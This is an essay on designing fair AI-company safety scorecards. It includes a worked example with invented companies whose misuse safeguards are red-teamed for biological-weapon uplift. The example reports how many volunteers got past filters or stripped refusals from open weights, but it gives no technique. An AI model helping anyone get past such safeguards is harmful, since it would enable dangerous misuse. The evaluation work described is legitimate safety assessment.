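Whether to compare products or companies depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A school choosing a chatbot needs evidence about a finished product, with its filters and settings, while a legislator considering an audit law needs evidence about companies. atsec's *reflections on security assurance*, written from an evaluation laboratory's point of view, describes the trade-off. Examining a product can justify high confidence in one version but not in later ones, while examining the developer's processes reveals more about future products but less about any particular one.

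A scope statement can be a single sentence that covers the models, products, risks, users and period. For example, "Since March 2026, the company has filtered biology requests to its newest model for all users of its own app, but not in the version it sells to other businesses." The exceptions are often the most useful part. Patel describes security targets that leave a function such as password checking to another system, so evaluators assume it works. An AI company does much the same when it leaves misuse monitoring to its customers.

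If one company has tested for biological and cyber risks and another only for biological ones, the rater can compare the biological tests and note that the second company has no cyber result. If the companies have not tested for any of the same risks, the rater should enter "not comparable".

To treat different methods fairly, the rater has to write down the goal before looking at how any company achieves it. For example, the goal might be that people without expert training cannot get real help with a biological weapon, rather than that the company has a misuse filter. A company might achieve that goal by filtering requests or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A company with an unusual method should have to show that the method works as well as the usual one, as vendors must under demonstrable conformance. Otherwise companies could describe any missing safeguard as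 an alternative approach.

The three labels for gaps need strict definitions. "Unknown" means the rater couldn't find out whether the company follows the practice. "Absent" means there is evidence that it doesn't. "Not applicable" means the risk the practice addresses cannot arise. An open-weight developer that cannot monitor users gets "absent" for monitoring, because people can still misuse its model. It gets "not applicable" for protecting those weights from theft, because anyone can already download them.

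When a rater doesn't know whether a company meets some criteria, the rater should give its score as a range instead of lowering it. If a company meets six of ten criteria, fails two and has two unknowns, its score is between 60% and 80%. A competitor that meets seven and fails three scores 70%, so the rater can't tell which company is ahead. Counting the unknowns as zeros would give the first company 60% and put the competitor ahead.

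Before publication, every company should get the same draft, questions, deadline and number of rounds of feedback. Companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index gained almost ten points on average after seeing their drafts, so readers need the scores from before and after to see how much the exchange changed them. A company that doesn't reply should keep its first score, with no extra penalty.

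The rater can announce the goals in advance but keep some of the tests secret until after publication. This makes it harder for a company to work out the minimum changes needed to pass, while all companies still know what they are supposed to achieve.

In step 10, a profile means a company's row-by-row results, not a protection profile. The rater should set minimum requirements before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular company. If the rater adds a total score, readers need to know whether the companies' ranking depends on how the rows are weighted.

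A scorecard should disclose the rater's ties beside the results, not in a footnote. These ties include its funders, any graded company it has advised, staff who used to work for one, and campaigns it runs. The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose have fields for much of this, and let auditors with privacy concerns describe their backgrounds anonymously or as a group.

### Two companies and one question

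Larch and Poplar are two invented AI companies. Larch hosts its model behind misuse filters, while Poplar publishes its model's weights. A government official with one inspection team asks how well each prevents help with biological weapons, because she wants to visit the weaker company first. An ordinary scorecard gives her this answer:

| Criterion | Larch | Poplar |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
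| Tests for biological risks before release | Yes | Yes |
| Uses outside testers | Yes | Yes |
| Filters dangerous requests | Yes | No |
| Watches for users who misuse the model | Yes | No |
| Can withdraw a faulty model | Yes | No |
| Pays outsiders to find weak safeguards | Yes | No |
| Removes dangerous material from training data | No | Yes |
| Total | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Larch looks much better, so she would send the team to Poplar.

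A rater using the eleven steps starts by narrowing the question. The official is worried about people with basic scientific training, not experts or governments, over the coming year. The rater therefore checks the claim that Larch's current model gives such people less help than Poplar's. The rater compares each model in the form an attacker can get. For Larch, that is the public service with its filters. For Poplar, it is the weights with the refusals stripped out, because anyone who downloads them can do that.

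The rater asks an independent laboratory to run the same tests on both companies' models. Volunteers with basic scientific training work on harmless stand-in tasks, which the laboratory marks out of 100. Volunteers with only a search engine average 20. Those using Larch's model with its filters switched off average 50, a gain of 30 points. Those using Poplar's model without its refusals average 22, a gain of 2 points, because Poplar had removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data.

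The laboratory then gives 40 other volunteers two days each to get past each company's safeguards, using methods that it hasn't announced. Two of them get past Larch's filters, and all 40 get past Poplar's refusals. If the volunteers who fail get no help at all, the average help is

Larch: 2/40 × 30 = 1.5 points

Poplar: 40/40 × 2 = 2 points

After both companies have replied to the draft, the rater publishes the table below. The table shows the evidence level wherever the rater relied on something other than the laboratory's tests, and the figures in brackets are 95% ranges.

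| What the rater compared | Larch | Poplar |
|---|---|---|
| Main means of prevention | Filters | Dangerous material removed from training data |
| Volunteers who got past the safeguards | 2 of 40 (0.6% to 17%) | 40 of 40 |
| Help to those who got past | 30 points | 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Average help | 1.5 points (0.2 to 5.1) | 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Watching for misuse | Carried out: an auditor saw records of closed accounts | Absent |
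| Withdrawing a faulty model | Carried out: Larch withdrew an earlier model in six hours | Absent |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Stated | Not applicable |
| Withstanding retraining on specialist data | Not applicable while the weights are secret | Unknown |
| Safeguards for users with special access | Unknown: 300 approved laboratories use the model without filters | Not applicable |

(Larch's range for average help allows for the small number of volunteers but treats the 30 points as exact.)

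The replies changed two entries. The rater had marked Poplar's removal of training data as "stated" in the draft, but changed the entry after Poplar supplied records of what it had removed. The rater also asked both companies to list any exceptions to their safeguards, and Larch disclosed the 300 laboratories. A statement above the table now says that Larch paid the rater for advice two years ago. The bug bounty no longer has its own row, because if it works, fewer volunteers should get past the filters.

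Larch's large lead has disappeared. The two ranges for average help overlap almost completely, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that Larch's model gives less help. But the models differ in an important way that can't be seen in the averages. Larch's model gives a lot of help to a few people, while Poplar's gives very little to everyone. Suppose the rater had set two minimum requirements in advance: nobody who gets past the safeguards should gain more than 10 points, and the company should be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. Larch would fail the first requirement, and Poplar would fail the second.

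The official now has good reason to visit Larch first. Its model is the only one that gave anyone substantial help, she has only Larch's word that thieves can't get the weights, and nobody has checked how the 300 laboratories control access. An inspection could lead to improvements in all three areas. Poplar can't recall the weights it has published, so an inspection there would be most useful before its next release, when the team could ask for a test of whether retraining restores the missing knowledge.

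Open-weight developers don't always do this well under the method. If Poplar had left the dangerous material in and its model had also added 30 points, its average help would have been 20 times Larch's. The fair table would then have favored Larch, as the ordinary scorecard did, but by much more than 7 to 4. Larch's result could also change quickly. If someone who got past its filters posted a method that worked for everyone, its average help could rise from 1.5 points to 30 until Larch fixed the problem.

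### The case for simple grades

The fair table takes longer to read than a letter grade and much longer to produce. Zach Stein-Perlman had doubts about the numbers on AI Lab Watch, but in the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he called them "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. He argued that they convey a lot of real information that more cautious designs would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose, usually where scores are extreme or the companies differ most.

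Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Numerical grades also make it easier to see whether a company is improving from year to year.

This is a good case for simple grades when the gaps are large. Someone who knows only the letter grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) will still correctly conclude that Anthropic has published much stronger evidence of its safety practices than Mistral. The case is weaker when a grade leads to a worse decision than no grade would. The ordinary scorecard would have led the official to Poplar, but without it she might have called both companies and asked what they did.

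Whether imperfect numbers are better than none depends on how often they mislead people in this way, and nobody seems to have measured that. A rater could estimate this by making the full comparison for a few randomly chosen pairs of companies, then checking how often the simple grades lead to the same decision.

Raters can drop the overall grade and still keep most of the public's attention. "Two of 40 volunteers got past Larch's filters" is short enough for a headline and harder to misread than a B+. Numbers on individual rows would still show readers where to look, which was the designer's main argument for using numbers.

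The time required is a more serious objection. FLI's 37 criteria, applied to nine companies, make 333 entries. If writing the scope statement and checking the evidence took two hours per entry, one person would need about 17 working weeks. Five criteria would take 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. For a small team, a few rows done properly are probably more useful than 37 rows of ticks.

### A short version for a small team

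1. Choose one question that somebody has to decide, and no more than five practices that bear on it.
2. For each company and practice, write one sentence on scope, quote the best evidence and give its level.
3. Mark every gap as unknown, absent or not applicable.
4. Send all the companies the same draft with the same two-week deadline, and keep the first version.
5. Publish both versions and your own ties, without a total.

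A team that works this way will mostly be comparing published evidence, and should make that clear in the title. Rather than run new tests itself, it can use results from an outside group that tested all the models the same way.

### Questions for a reader

Someone facing an existing scorecard can ask much the same questions as the rater. Stanford HAI gives an example of why the match between test and claim matters. People often use GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about how well AI systems reason. For a safety scorecard, the most useful questions are:

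- What decision is the score meant to help with, and is it the one I have to make?
- Does the score describe the company, one of its models or the product I would use?
- When two companies both get a "yes", do their practices cover the same models, risks and users?
- Did the rater see a promise, a record of work or a test result?
- How did the rater score missing information?
- Could every company reply, and how much did the scores change afterwards?
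- Is the gap larger than the likely error, and would other reasonable weights reverse it?
- Who funds the rater, and has it advised any of the companies?
- Has the company released a new model or changed its policy since the rater collected the evidence?

A reader with only ten minutes should pick the row that matters most to their decision and read the evidence for the two leading companies.
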